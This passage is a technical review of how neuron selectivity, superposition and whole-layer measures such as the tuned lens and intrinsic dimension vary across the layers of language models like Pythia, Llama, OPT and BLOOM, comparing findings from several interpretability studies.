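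To test the claim about early layers, Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compound words whose parts mean something different on their own, such as "social security", "blood pressure" and "living room". For each, they collected 2,000 short passages that end with the compound, 4,000 that end with the first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that end with the second word preceded by something else. The probe used only the activations at the last token.

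In Pythia, a neuron in the first layer cannot detect compound words. The attention and MLP blocks of a layer work in parallel, so the first MLP block receives only the current token, with no information about the previous word. The search for compound words therefore starts in the second layer.

The early neurons that passed this test proved polysemantic on ordinary text. One of them, in the second layer of the smallest model, fires on "prime factors" and also on the fragment "International Coven". Its activation alone does not give later layers enough information to distinguish the two phrases.

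The three neurons for "social security" resolve the ambiguity together, like the three in the "hot dog" table. They are in the same layer and respond little to the two words when they occur apart. Their summed activations separate the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They give similar examples for all 21 compounds from the second, third and fourth of Pythia 1B's 16 layers.

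It is harder to establish how many neurons the model uses for a compound. A probe may classify nearly every example correctly with a few neurons and still leave only a narrow gap between the weakest signal for a true example and the strongest for a false one. The researchers therefore also measured logistic loss, which penalises narrow gaps as well as errors. The loss fell steadily as they added neurons, roughly as a power law, and then stopped falling at a fairly sharp bend. They suggest that the bend may mark the number of neurons the model uses for the compound. If so, the model uses more neurons than a probe needs for a good F1 score.

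### A sign of superposition in the weights

Probing can only reveal superposition for features that someone has labeled. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of superposition in the weights, using a small geometric model to predict what that sign would be.

Suppose that *n* features share a space of two dimensions and only one feature is active at a time. Place them at equal distances around a circle of radius α. To read out feature *j* while feature *i* is active, a neuron computes

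$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{n} + b\right)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and *b* is the neuron's bias. The correct feature should give 1, and its nearest neighbours on the circle should give 0:

$$\alpha^2 + b = 1, \qquad \alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n} + b = 0$$

Solving these equations gives

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = -\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}$$

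As the number of features on the circle rises from five to twenty, α rises from about 1.2 to about 4.5 and *b* falls from about −0.45 to about −19. The product of the weight norm and the bias falls from about −0.5 to about −88. Neighbouring features become more alike as more are added, so the neuron needs large weights to amplify the small difference between them and a strongly negative bias to keep it from firing on the wrong ones.

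The researchers calculated this product for every neuron in every layer of all seven models. The early layers differed from the others in the way the geometric model predicts. From this and earlier work on toy models, they concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest, including the late layers. The study reports no other comparison that covers every layer of every model.

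This evidence is indirect, though, because large weights and negative biases could also appear in a layer whose neurons are all monosemantic. The geometric model has one neuron for each feature, and the crowding happens in the residual stream that the neurons read from. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that crowding in the stream probably accompanies crowding among neurons.

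The task of the early layers could also explain part of the pattern. A neuron that detects a pair of words must not activate when only one of them is present. The simplest way is to compute ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), where *x* and *y* are 1 if the respective word is present and 0 otherwise. This requires a negative bias even if the neuron responds only to this pair. A layer full of word-pair detectors would therefore tend to have negative biases with or without superposition.

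### Dedicated neurons for context

Gurnee and colleagues expected dedicated neurons for features that describe a whole passage, because these features affect the prediction of so many tokens. They found neurons active almost only on French text, on code in the programming language Go, or on documents from the US patent office, along with 21 other such "context neurons".

These neurons might help the model distinguish between uses of the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in Pythia 1B fires on it only if the surrounding code is in Go. A later layer can combine this signal with the token to predict what usually follows "return" in Go, rather than in Python or Java.

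The researchers then ablated context neurons one at a time by fixing each at zero for every token. This made the model noticeably worse at predicting text in the neuron's own context but hardly affected its predictions on other text. The effect depended heavily on model size. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B.

The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect is 40 times smaller, so each neuron may contribute less. The larger model may also have several French neurons, or other ways of detecting French text. A neuron can be an excellent indicator of French in any of these cases, so its F1 is a poor guide to how much the model would lose without it.

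Selectivity was an even poorer guide to importance for facts about people. The researchers found neurons that indicate a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive, but ablating any one of them had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people after seeing a few examples. Other neurons may have duplicated the information, or an earlier layer may have already computed the fact and the selective neuron only responded to it. In the second case, the most selective neuron would be in a later layer than the one that computes the feature.

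Gurnee and colleagues are also cautious about calling the context neurons monosemantic. The French neuron fires on some French names in English text, and many of the code neurons do not fire on comments. Each neuron could plausibly still represent a single feature despite these exceptions, but it might also respond to an unrelated feature so rare that a random sample of text could easily miss it.

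### A German neuron followed through training

Some of the same researchers later studied a context neuron for German in the fourth of Pythia 70M's six layers (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023, *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*). The neuron distinguishes German from English parliamentary proceedings with an F1 of 0.97. When they fixed it at its average value on English text, the model's loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

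Of the model's 12,288 neurons, 229 reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German at some point in training. Most soon lost their selectivity, and ablating most of them made no noticeable difference to the model's predictions. If the researchers had counted selective neurons in each layer early in training, they would mainly have counted these.

The important German neuron directly raises the probability of tokens that are common in German. It also affects later layers, which recognise and continue certain three-token sequences only when the neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues collected 189 such sequences, choosing ones that depend on the neuron, and found that ablating it more than doubled the loss on them.

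The later layers represent these sequences of German tokens with a shared code rather than a separate neuron for each, but they still depend on a single neuron's output for the fact that the text is German. This resembles the pattern in proposition (b), a dedicated neuron in one layer followed by a shared code, except that the neuron and the shared code represent different information. A drop in the number of nameable neurons after the fourth layer would therefore not mean that the model had spread "this text is German" over many neurons.

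### When a feature needs several neurons

Superposition and composition are two reasons a feature may take several neurons to read. A third is that the feature may be a union of narrower features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "athlete", which a model might represent with separate dedicated neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on.

Checking which neurons fire together can identify a union, because each athlete should activate only one of its neurons. This check can't distinguish a composition, such as "living female soccer player", from a feature in superposition, because in both cases all the neurons fire at once.

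A researcher's categories may be wrong in other ways too. The study found neurons that fire on the names of particular kinds of athlete. Averaging each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary showed that most of them respond to a sport in general, including its athletes' names, while the "hockey player" neuron seemed to respond to text about Canada.

The case for superposition is stronger for compound words. The phrases that activate one of these neurons share no plausible theme, so they are unlikely to be parts of a composition. The neurons also have higher recall than precision, as expected of polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that GPT-3 could not have a separate neuron for each name. It has roughly 5 million neurons but probably has information about more people than that, and most names consist of several tokens that the model must first combine.

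Some features in the study needed far more than three neurons. Sparse probes were poor at telling true statements from false ones, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that the probe was detecting something like surprise at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood. Prefixes and suffixes were not sparsely represented either. They are properties of single tokens that the token's embedding already contains, so neurons may not need to compute them.

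### What the study reports about layers

On average, the larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but this varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew, while results for parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and capitals used for shouting in online posts.

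These curves don't show how selectivity changes from layer to layer, because Gurnee and colleagues take each feature's highest F1 across a model's layers and then average over the features in a collection. The best layer may also change with *k*, so one curve could combine the single-neuron score of one layer with the 256-neuron score of another. The appendices show the best neuron in every layer for only two properties, gender and whether a person is alive, and only in Pythia 6.9B.

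The exact positions of a few neurons are known. The table includes the German neuron and numbers layers from 1, whereas the Pythia papers number them from 0.

| What the neuron responds to | Model | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated phrases | 70M | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| German text | 70M | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Go code | 1B | 7 of 16 | 0.44 |
| Passive verbs and neighbouring prepositions | 6.9B | 9 of 32 | 0.28 |
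| Most verbs, but not passive ones | 6.9B | 10 of 32 | 0.31 |

The researchers picked these neurons as illustrations, so the table cannot show where selectivity peaks. It does show that "early" and "middle" are loose terms, since the two verb neurons in the largest model are at a slightly lower relative depth than the neuron for unrelated phrases in the smallest one.

Gurnee and colleagues write only that single neurons "seemingly" encode higher-level features, "predominantly in middle layers", and that nobody can yet show conclusively that a neuron is monosemantic. Their results support a rise in neuron selectivity from the early to the middle layers. Shared codes come before dedicated neurons, which is the reverse of the order in proposition (b).

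Even this rise could reflect the features rather than the layers, because both change together. The evidence for shared codes comes from compound words in early layers, while the evidence for dedicated neurons comes mainly from languages and document types in later ones. The study does not follow French from the first layer to the last to see whether a shared code turns into a dedicated one. A model that always used shared codes to detect compound words early and dedicated neurons to detect languages later would produce the same findings, even if no layer were more selective than another for a given feature.

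The seven models also all belong to one family, Pythia, and were trained on the same collection of text. Even in 2023, the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models. Gurnee and colleagues thought their basic findings would probably hold for models such as GPT-4, but they did not test any other family.

The study does not show that dedicated neurons give way to shared codes in late layers, and its probes were not well suited to testing this because they looked for properties of the input text. If late neurons mostly help determine the next token, as in the layout from the SoLU models, they could get low scores on a probe for French or for verbs even if each has one clear function. Gurnee and colleagues suggest probing for properties of the output instead, such as whether the next token is a verb, but leave this to future work.

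Interpreting a late neuron is difficult even when its effect on the output is clear. Suppose a model completes "A famous landmark in Paris is" with "Eiffel Tower", which takes four tokens: "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". A neuron that fires on "iff" and promotes "el" might be helping to spell out a name that the model had determined before it produced "E". It might also be identifying the name only from the tokens so far. The "stragglers" neuron of Elhage and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way, because it would fire on "st" and promote "rag" in either case.

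## Where other studies find selective neurons

The Pythia study left open whether dedicated neurons become rarer in late layers. Other researchers have counted the selective neurons in each layer, usually for one kind of feature at a time. Few of these counts peak in the middle layers, and for some features those layers have the fewest selective neurons.

### Languages

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* counts language neurons in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and SmolLM3-3B, which has 36. It covers seven languages. One set of counts uses LAPE, the entropy of how often a neuron fires in each language, and keeps the 1% of a model's neurons with the lowest values. The other uses the paper's own score and keeps neurons whose activations in one language overlap little with those in the rest. The selected neurons fall into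 the four quarters of each model as follows:

| Quarter of the layers | Llama, LAPE | Llama, overlap | SmolLM3, LAPE | SmolLM3, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 5% | 14% | 13% |
| Second | 4% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Third | 24% | 12% | 20% | 11% |
| Last | 67% | 80% | 64% | 75% |

The paper calls these distributions U-shaped. The description fits SmolLM3 fairly well, since its fifth layer has 243 LAPE neurons, more than any other layer before the 31st. In Llama, the early peak is barely visible. Under both scores, the maximum is in layer 29 of Llama (counting from 1) and in the last layer of SmolLM3.

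In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to the same Llama model with 21 languages and a different collection of text. They found most language neurons in layers 18 to 29, with the highest counts in layers 28 and 29 and only small bumps in the first half. Mistral-Nemo and two multilingual Aya models had similar profiles. They contrast this late concentration with earlier studies of Llama 2, BLOOM and Phi-2, which had reported language neurons at both ends of the network. However, the 2026 paper describes almost the same profile as U-shaped, and its LAPE counts are also highest in layers 28 and 29.

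Firing rates could distort these counts. LAPE treats a neuron as active when its value is positive, and Gurgurov and colleagues discard neurons that are rarely active in every language. A layer might therefore have more language neurons just because its neurons fire more often. Activity in Llama-3.1-8B also follows a U shape across layers, with the average neuron positive on 38% of tokens in the first layer, 16% in the 18th and 48% in the last. But firing rates probably aren't the main cause of the late peak, because the last layer is the most active and has only a quarter as many LAPE neurons as layer 29. The overlap score, which doesn't depend on the sign of the activations, also peaks in layer 29, even though only 989 neurons are selected by both scores.

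*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* controls for the possibility that neurons near the output seem important only because no later layers can correct them. Replacing the activations of a language's own neurons with their averages over the other languages raised the model's loss on that language by 1.20 on average. Shifting the same number of random neurons in the same layers, by the same number of standard deviations, raised it by only 0.013. Gurgurov and colleagues could also change the language of Llama's answers by switching off the neurons for the question's language and adding another language's typical activations to that language's neurons. The model answered in the intended language 42% of the time when they used the most selective 1% of neurons, and 55% of the time when they used the most selective 5%.

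The totals depend on what counts as a language neuron. By the overlap score, Llama has only 27 neurons specific to Chinese but 376 that Chinese shares with one or two other languages, most often Japanese. Replacing the activations of the 27 raised the loss on Chinese text by 0.009, while doing the same to the neurons for Chinese and Japanese together raised it by 1.24. Counting only single-language neurons would suggest that Llama has hardly any neurons dedicated to Chinese. The shared neurons are in even later layers than the single-language ones, and a quarter of them are in the last layer.

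### Case, gender and parts of speech

Units selective for grammatical categories have a different pair of peaks. In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) studied ParsBERT, a 12-layer model trained only on Persian, by running it on text in eight other languages. They used LAPE with grammatical categories in place of languages. Units selective for case, which marks a noun's role in the sentence, were few in layer 1, numerous in layer 2, scarce in the middle layers and most numerous in layer 12. Units selective for grammatical gender were also most common in layers 2 and 12. Units selective for parts of speech were more common in the early and late layers than in the middle.

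However, these units are the 768 coordinates of each layer's output, not neurons inside the MLP blocks. ParsBERT is also an encoder, which processes a whole sentence at once, so its last layer serves a different purpose from the last layer of a model that predicts the next token.

The units that seem selective for case and gender in ParsBERT may respond to particular languages rather than to grammar. ParsBERT was trained on Persian, which has no grammatical gender and, apart from a debated object marker, no case. A probe on whole layers of the model recovered almost nothing about case in German, Russian or Turkish, which all mark it extensively. Most of the case-selective units are selective for the instrumental ("with a hammer"), and most of the gender-selective ones for the neuter. Only some of the eight languages have these categories, so a unit that responds to Russian text could look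 like a unit for the instrumental. Units selective for a language are also most common in layer 2 and the top layers, so the peaks for case and gender may reflect selectivity for language.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons that influence the part of speech of the next word. They gave Llama-3-8B the beginnings of sentences that should continue with a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. To score neuron *i*, they used integrated gradients, which add up the neuron's effect on the prediction as its value rises from zero to its actual value $\bar f_i$:

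$$\text{score}_i = \bar f_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar f_i)}{\partial f_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *P* is the probability of the predicted output. In Llama's gated MLP blocks, the researchers applied the score to the factor that does not pass through the nonlinearity.

For each sentence, the researchers kept the top 5% of neurons in every layer. They then took the 100 neurons that appeared most often for each part of speech in each layer. They used a chi-squared test to remove neurons that appeared about equally often for all four parts of speech, after allowing for how common each was in the data. This left 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of the model's total. Disabling them all changed the part of speech of the next word in 41% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when they disabled random neurons.

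The researchers conclude that grammar neurons are present in all layers, but their procedure makes this result almost inevitable because at least 100 neurons per layer reach the final test. The share of those neurons that pass is more informative. It is about half in layers 9 to 12, rises to about 94% in layers 23 to 25, and falls back to about half in the last two layers. By this measure, selectivity for the next word's part of speech is highest about three quarters of the way through the model.

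Saki Norouzi and colleagues also trained a classifier on each layer to predict a word's part of speech from which of the selected neurons were influential. Average accuracy was 0.73 in the first five layers and 0.92 in the last five. Part of this rise may come from the method, which measures influence on the model's own prediction, because the neurons closest to the output have the most direct connection to that prediction. The ablation can't separate the layers' effects because it disabled neurons in all of them at once.

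### Word senses during training

Riemenschneider and Frank followed neurons for 200 word senses, such as "earthquake", through the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers. For each sense, they selected the 500 neurons with the highest average precision, which measures how well a neuron's activation ranks sentences with the concept above the others. They counted how many of these neurons were in each layer.

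Before any training, the first layer had more selective neurons than any other, because even random weights respond to the words that sentences about one concept share. This lead grew early in training. By step 100,000, the distribution had changed completely, and it changed little afterwards. The first layers still had many selective neurons, but across the later layers the number fell to a low at layer 10, rose to two separate peaks, and fell again in the last layer.

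The low point is at a relative depth of 0.42, close to where the common picture puts the maximum. Some of the early concentration probably reflects the test rather than the model, since it appears even without training. Riemenschneider and Frank separated words from meanings by translating the sentences and checking whether the same neurons were selected in each language. The languages shared few selected neurons in the early layers and the most in layers 10 to 17. On average, two languages shared about one sixth of their top 500 neurons.

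The effect of activating these neurons changed during training. At step 10,000, setting the "earthquake" neurons found in Spanish text to their typical values made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, the same procedure mostly produced English text about earthquakes. So neurons that represent a meaning independently of language seem to be most common in the middle of the model. But this result is about sharing between languages, and a neuron that responds only to the Spanish word can be just as selective.

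### Tokens and positions

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found many highly selective neurons in the first half of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, so a neuron is either active or inactive. On more than 20 million tokens of varied text, over 70% of the neurons in some early layers of the largest model never became active. The second half of the model had almost no such "dead" neurons. The remaining neurons were active least often in the early layers with the most dead neurons.

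Many of the live neurons in the first half are token detectors. A neuron counted as a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time when one of a few tokens was present, and if these tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model has 5,351 of them. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Each layer covers at most 1,500 tokens, but the layers mostly cover different ones, and together they cover more than 10,000. Neurons for two- and three-token sequences follow a similar pattern.

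These neurons also affect what the model predicts, which a test based only on inputs would miss. The "weather" neuron makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely and reduces the signal for "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors write a vector that points away from the tokens that activate them. They seem to help turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one.

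Other OPT neurons respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of the token. Voita and colleagues identified them by measuring the mutual information between position and whether a neuron fires. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover the whole range of positions. The number of positional neurons rises and falls twice with depth, once in the first third of the model and again in the remaining layers, where the positional patterns are weaker. The researchers suggest that the model first uses position to detect short phrases and later to handle longer contexts.

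Voita and colleagues explain the difference between the halves by the number of features relative to the number of neurons. Tokens and common phrases are limited in number, so an early layer can give some of them their own neurons. Later layers represent finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the available neurons. If this is right, dedicated neurons come first and shared codes later, which is the order in proposition (b) without a peak in the middle.

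The Pythia study found nearly the opposite, that early layers use shared codes for compound words. The two findings may concern different features, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but far more possible pairs. The dead neurons are harder to reconcile with the argument from superposition. A layer with more features than neurons is unlikely to leave most of its neurons unused, though these neurons may respond to things too rare to occur in 20 million tokens.

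Neither result settles what happens in late layers. The counts of token detectors cover only the first half of OPT, and a late neuron could be selective for legal documents but fail the test because it responds to thousands of different tokens in them. The early pattern also depends on model design. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which unlike the others applies its rescaling step after each block instead of before it, has no dead neurons and no comparable token-level sparsity.

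### Explanations written by GPT-4

All these studies start from a list of features, which biases the result towards layers that represent those features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, avoided such a list. They gave GPT-4 text excerpts along with a neuron's activations on them, and asked it to describe briefly what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and they scored each description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. They did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL.

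Their method worked poorly on larger models, and they suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. This is limited evidence that neurons become less selective with depth, because the descriptions, like the Pythia probes, cover only the text that activates a neuron and not its effect on the output.

The scores are also weak evidence of selectivity. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL fire on all the text that fits their description and on nothing else. They also tested whether changing a neuron's value affects how the model handles the concept described. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no such effect. A trend in these scores might therefore show where GPT-4 writes more convincing descriptions rather than where neurons are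 more selective.

### Why the profiles differ

The table collects the profiles that come with a definite location. Layers count from 1, and the numbers in brackets are relative depths.

| Study | Model | Feature | Measure | Where selective neurons are most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* | Llama-3.1-8B | Language | LAPE and overlap | Layer 29 of 32 (0.91) |
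| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* | SmolLM3-3B | Language | LAPE and overlap | Layer 36 of 36 (1.0), with a smaller early cluster |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Language | LAPE | Layers 28 and 29 of 32 (0.88–0.91) |
| Basirat and colleagues | ParsBERT | Case, gender | LAPE on layer outputs | Layers 2 and 12 of 12 (0.17 and 1.0) |
| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Next word's part of speech | Influence on the output | Layer 24 of 32 (0.75) |
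| Riemenschneider and Frank | BLOOM-560M | Word senses | Average precision, top 500 | First layers and two later peaks; low at layer 10 of 24 (0.42) |
| Voita and colleagues | OPT, up to 66B | Single tokens | Firing on a few tokens only | Many in the first half, the only half examined |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the features the studies examine. The language of a text is visible in individual input tokens, and the model also has to choose output tokens in the right language. In the middle layers, it can process content that is largely the same in every language, which would explain why language neurons are rare there. When Gurgurov and colleagues converted the intermediate states of Llama-3.1-8B into tokens, tokens in the target language mostly appeared from about layer 25 onwards, close to where the language neurons are. In BLOOM-560M, a probe on whole layers also identified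 the language less accurately in the middle than at the end.

Topic and document type, by contrast, are context-level features. A single token such as "the" gives no evidence that a text is a patent, so the model has to combine evidence from many tokens. The resulting information helps predict a wide range of tokens without determining any one of them. Neurons for such features could well be most selective in the middle layers, as the context neurons in Pythia suggest. But Pythia's context neurons also include neurons for French and German, so the distinction between token-level and context-level features cannot fully explain where neurons are most selective.

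The studies also summarise a layer differently. Gurnee and colleagues mostly looked for the best single neuron, while the language studies count all neurons that pass a threshold. These two statistics can peak in different layers. None of the language studies reports the best neuron in every layer, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

How neurons are selected matters just as much. A single threshold for the whole model, as in the LAPE counts, can leave some layers with almost no selected neurons. A fixed quota for each layer, as in the part-of-speech study, guarantees that every layer has some. Taking the top 500 neurons across the model for each word sense can also leave some layers with almost none, but it always returns 500 neurons, even for a sense that no neuron represents well.

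Models differ even with the same method and languages. SmolLM3 has 14% of its LAPE neurons in the first quarter of its layers, almost three times the share in Llama. The reports of language neurons at both ends of Llama 2, BLOOM and Phi-2 may likewise reflect those models rather than a mistake in the later studies.

How selective neurons are distributed over depth varies with the type of feature, and even the neurons that independently trained models share show no consistent pattern. A peak in the middle layers is plausible for some features of context. For language in recent multilingual models, however, the number of selective neurons is highest near the end, and the late layers have far more dedicated neurons than the middle ones. Proposition (b) therefore has the direction wrong for language if one counts dedicated neurons.

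## What the tuned lens and other whole-layer measurements show

Many claims about depth in language models come from measurements of a layer's whole activation vector, not its individual neurons. Some of these measurements improve all the way to the last layer. Others peak in the middle layers, where single neurons are commonly thought to be most selective, so readers can easily take them as support for that view.

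### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

A language model turns its residual stream into a prediction only once, after the last layer. It rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied this last step to earlier layers of GPT-2, a method known as the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

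Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ. The final stream is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, so the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing. In GPT-2, these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily with depth.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works badly on several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction is often the token the model has just read. It is also biased, because when its predictions are averaged over a lot of text, some tokens get much more probability than the final layer gives them. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differ by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ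 by only 0.0068 bits, even though the models are very different in size.

There are two likely reasons for these failures. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so leaving it out gives the unembedding matrix a kind of vector it never normally receives. The model may also represent the same information along different directions at different layers. The tuned lens corrects for the first problem with a learned vector $b_\ell$ and for the second with a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

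$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix and vector, which Belrose and colleagues together call a translator. They train it while leaving the model itself unchanged. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final prediction *p* and the lens's prediction *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

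The sum runs over all tokens *v* and is zero when the two predictions are identical. The translator is trained to match the model's own output rather than the actual next token, so training does not reward it for learning anything about language that the model has not learned.

Belrose and colleagues scored the predictions by their perplexity on held-out text. A perplexity of 10 means the prediction is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its perplexity fell with depth.

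Some of this fall comes from the method itself. At the end of the network, a translator that changes nothing reproduces the model's output exactly, so the KL divergence there is zero. A tuned lens scored on its own training objective must therefore do best at the end, regardless of what the neurons in the middle layers are like.

On other measures, an earlier layer can do better than the last one. Belrose and colleagues gave models a classification task with wrongly labelled examples in the prompt. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the tuned lens's answers peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The early layer therefore contained information for a better answer that the final output did not reflect.

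Average profiles also hide differences between inputs. For each question in eleven multiple-choice tasks, the researchers recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing. Answers tended to settle in later layers for questions that the model had taken longer to learn during training, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. Because this layer varies by question, a curve averaged over all questions does not show a single layer where the prediction forms.

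### Drift between layers

The translators are needed because of what the paper calls representational drift. To measure it in Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how the coordinates of the stream vary together. They compared the matrices *A* and *B* of every pair of layers using

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

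where $\langle A,B\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The similarity is 1 if the stream varies along the same directions in the same proportions at both layers.

Two coordinates with very high variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison between layers. After the researchers removed them, the similarity between layers declined smoothly with the distance between them. Across models, the covariance often changes sharply at the last layer, which helps explain why the logit lens is inaccurate at earlier ones.

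They also applied each translator to layers it had not been trained on. The resulting increase in loss, which they call the transfer penalty, was small for nearby layers. Across pairs of layers, the penalty had a rank correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity, so translators tended to transfer better between layers whose streams vary in similar ways. The penalty was higher when a translator was trained on a layer with the two outlying coordinates and tested on a layer without them than in the reverse case.

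Drift can mislead anyone tracking a feature across layers. Suppose French text shifts the stream along one direction at layer 10 and another at layer 25. A probe trained at layer 10 would fail at layer 25, while a new probe trained there might work perfectly. The old probe's failure would not show whether the feature had spread over more neurons.

Neighbouring layers are nonetheless very similar in Pythia. Belrose and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia 6.9B and found that perplexity barely changed unless they removed the first layer, which did serious damage. They also found that what each layer adds to the residual stream nearly always points slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Both results fit their view that each layer slightly improves a running prediction.

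### Directions that affect the prediction

A lens could make good predictions from information that the model itself ignores. To check this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions in the stream that matter most to the lens. They erase a direction *v* by replacing the stream's component along it with its average value. The influence of *v* on a function *f*, such as the tuned lens, is the average change in the prediction:

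$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\right]$$

where $r(h,v)$ is the stream after the erasure. The algorithm searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

The researchers then erased the same directions from the model's own stream and let the remaining layers run. At the 18th layer of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model. However, every direction had at least 0.002 bits of influence on the model, including those the lens hardly used. This may be because later attention blocks read the stream at other tokens, while the lens reads only one token at a time.

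A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the stream's values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text. The lens's predictions and the model's predictions changed in similar ways, and the changes agreed more closely in later layers.

The directions these experiments identify in the residual stream need not line up with any of its coordinates, let alone with MLP neurons. The experiments also cannot give a full list of features, because superposition allows a model to represent more features than the stream has dimensions. The directions must be at right angles, so their number cannot exceed that limit.

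The closest the paper comes to studying neurons is an appendix on the MLP weights of a small Pythia model. The researchers used the lens to find the tokens most closely associated with each neuron's input and output vectors, then used separately trained word embeddings to score how similar those tokens are to one another. With the tuned lens, output vectors scored 0.163 on average, compared with 0.153 for randomly shuffled weights. Input vectors scored 0.156, compared with 0.126 for shuffled weights.

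The neurons' vectors are therefore associated with somewhat more coherent sets of tokens than expected by chance. But the paper gives only one average score for the whole model, and the score does not depend on when a neuron fires. The paper does not report how neuron selectivity changes from layer to layer, either in the main text or in the appendices. The tuned lens results are therefore not evidence that neuron selectivity peaks in the middle layers or that late layers use distributed codes.

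### Intrinsic dimension

Other whole-layer measures do peak at intermediate layers. One is intrinsic dimension, the number of values needed to describe a set of points locally. For example, a curled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated it for activation vectors from the distances between neighbouring points. In a space of *d* dimensions, the number of points within a distance *r* grows roughly as $r^d$. In high dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is therefore only slightly farther away than the nearest. If μ is the ratio of these two distances, the simplest version of the method uses

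$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{\mu^{d+1}}, \qquad \hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

where *f* is the probability density of μ and $\hat d$ is the estimate from *N* points. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only about 1.07 in ten. Cheng and colleagues used a more general version that compares more distant neighbours. This let them choose a scale at which the estimate was stable, because noise distorts it at short distances and curvature can distort it at long ones.

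The study used OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models, each with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. It recorded the residual stream at the last token of 20-token passages from three collections of text. The recorded states had an intrinsic dimension on the order of ten, although the stream has 4,096 coordinates.

In four of the models, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 until roughly layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. All five models also had a second peak near the end, usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo.

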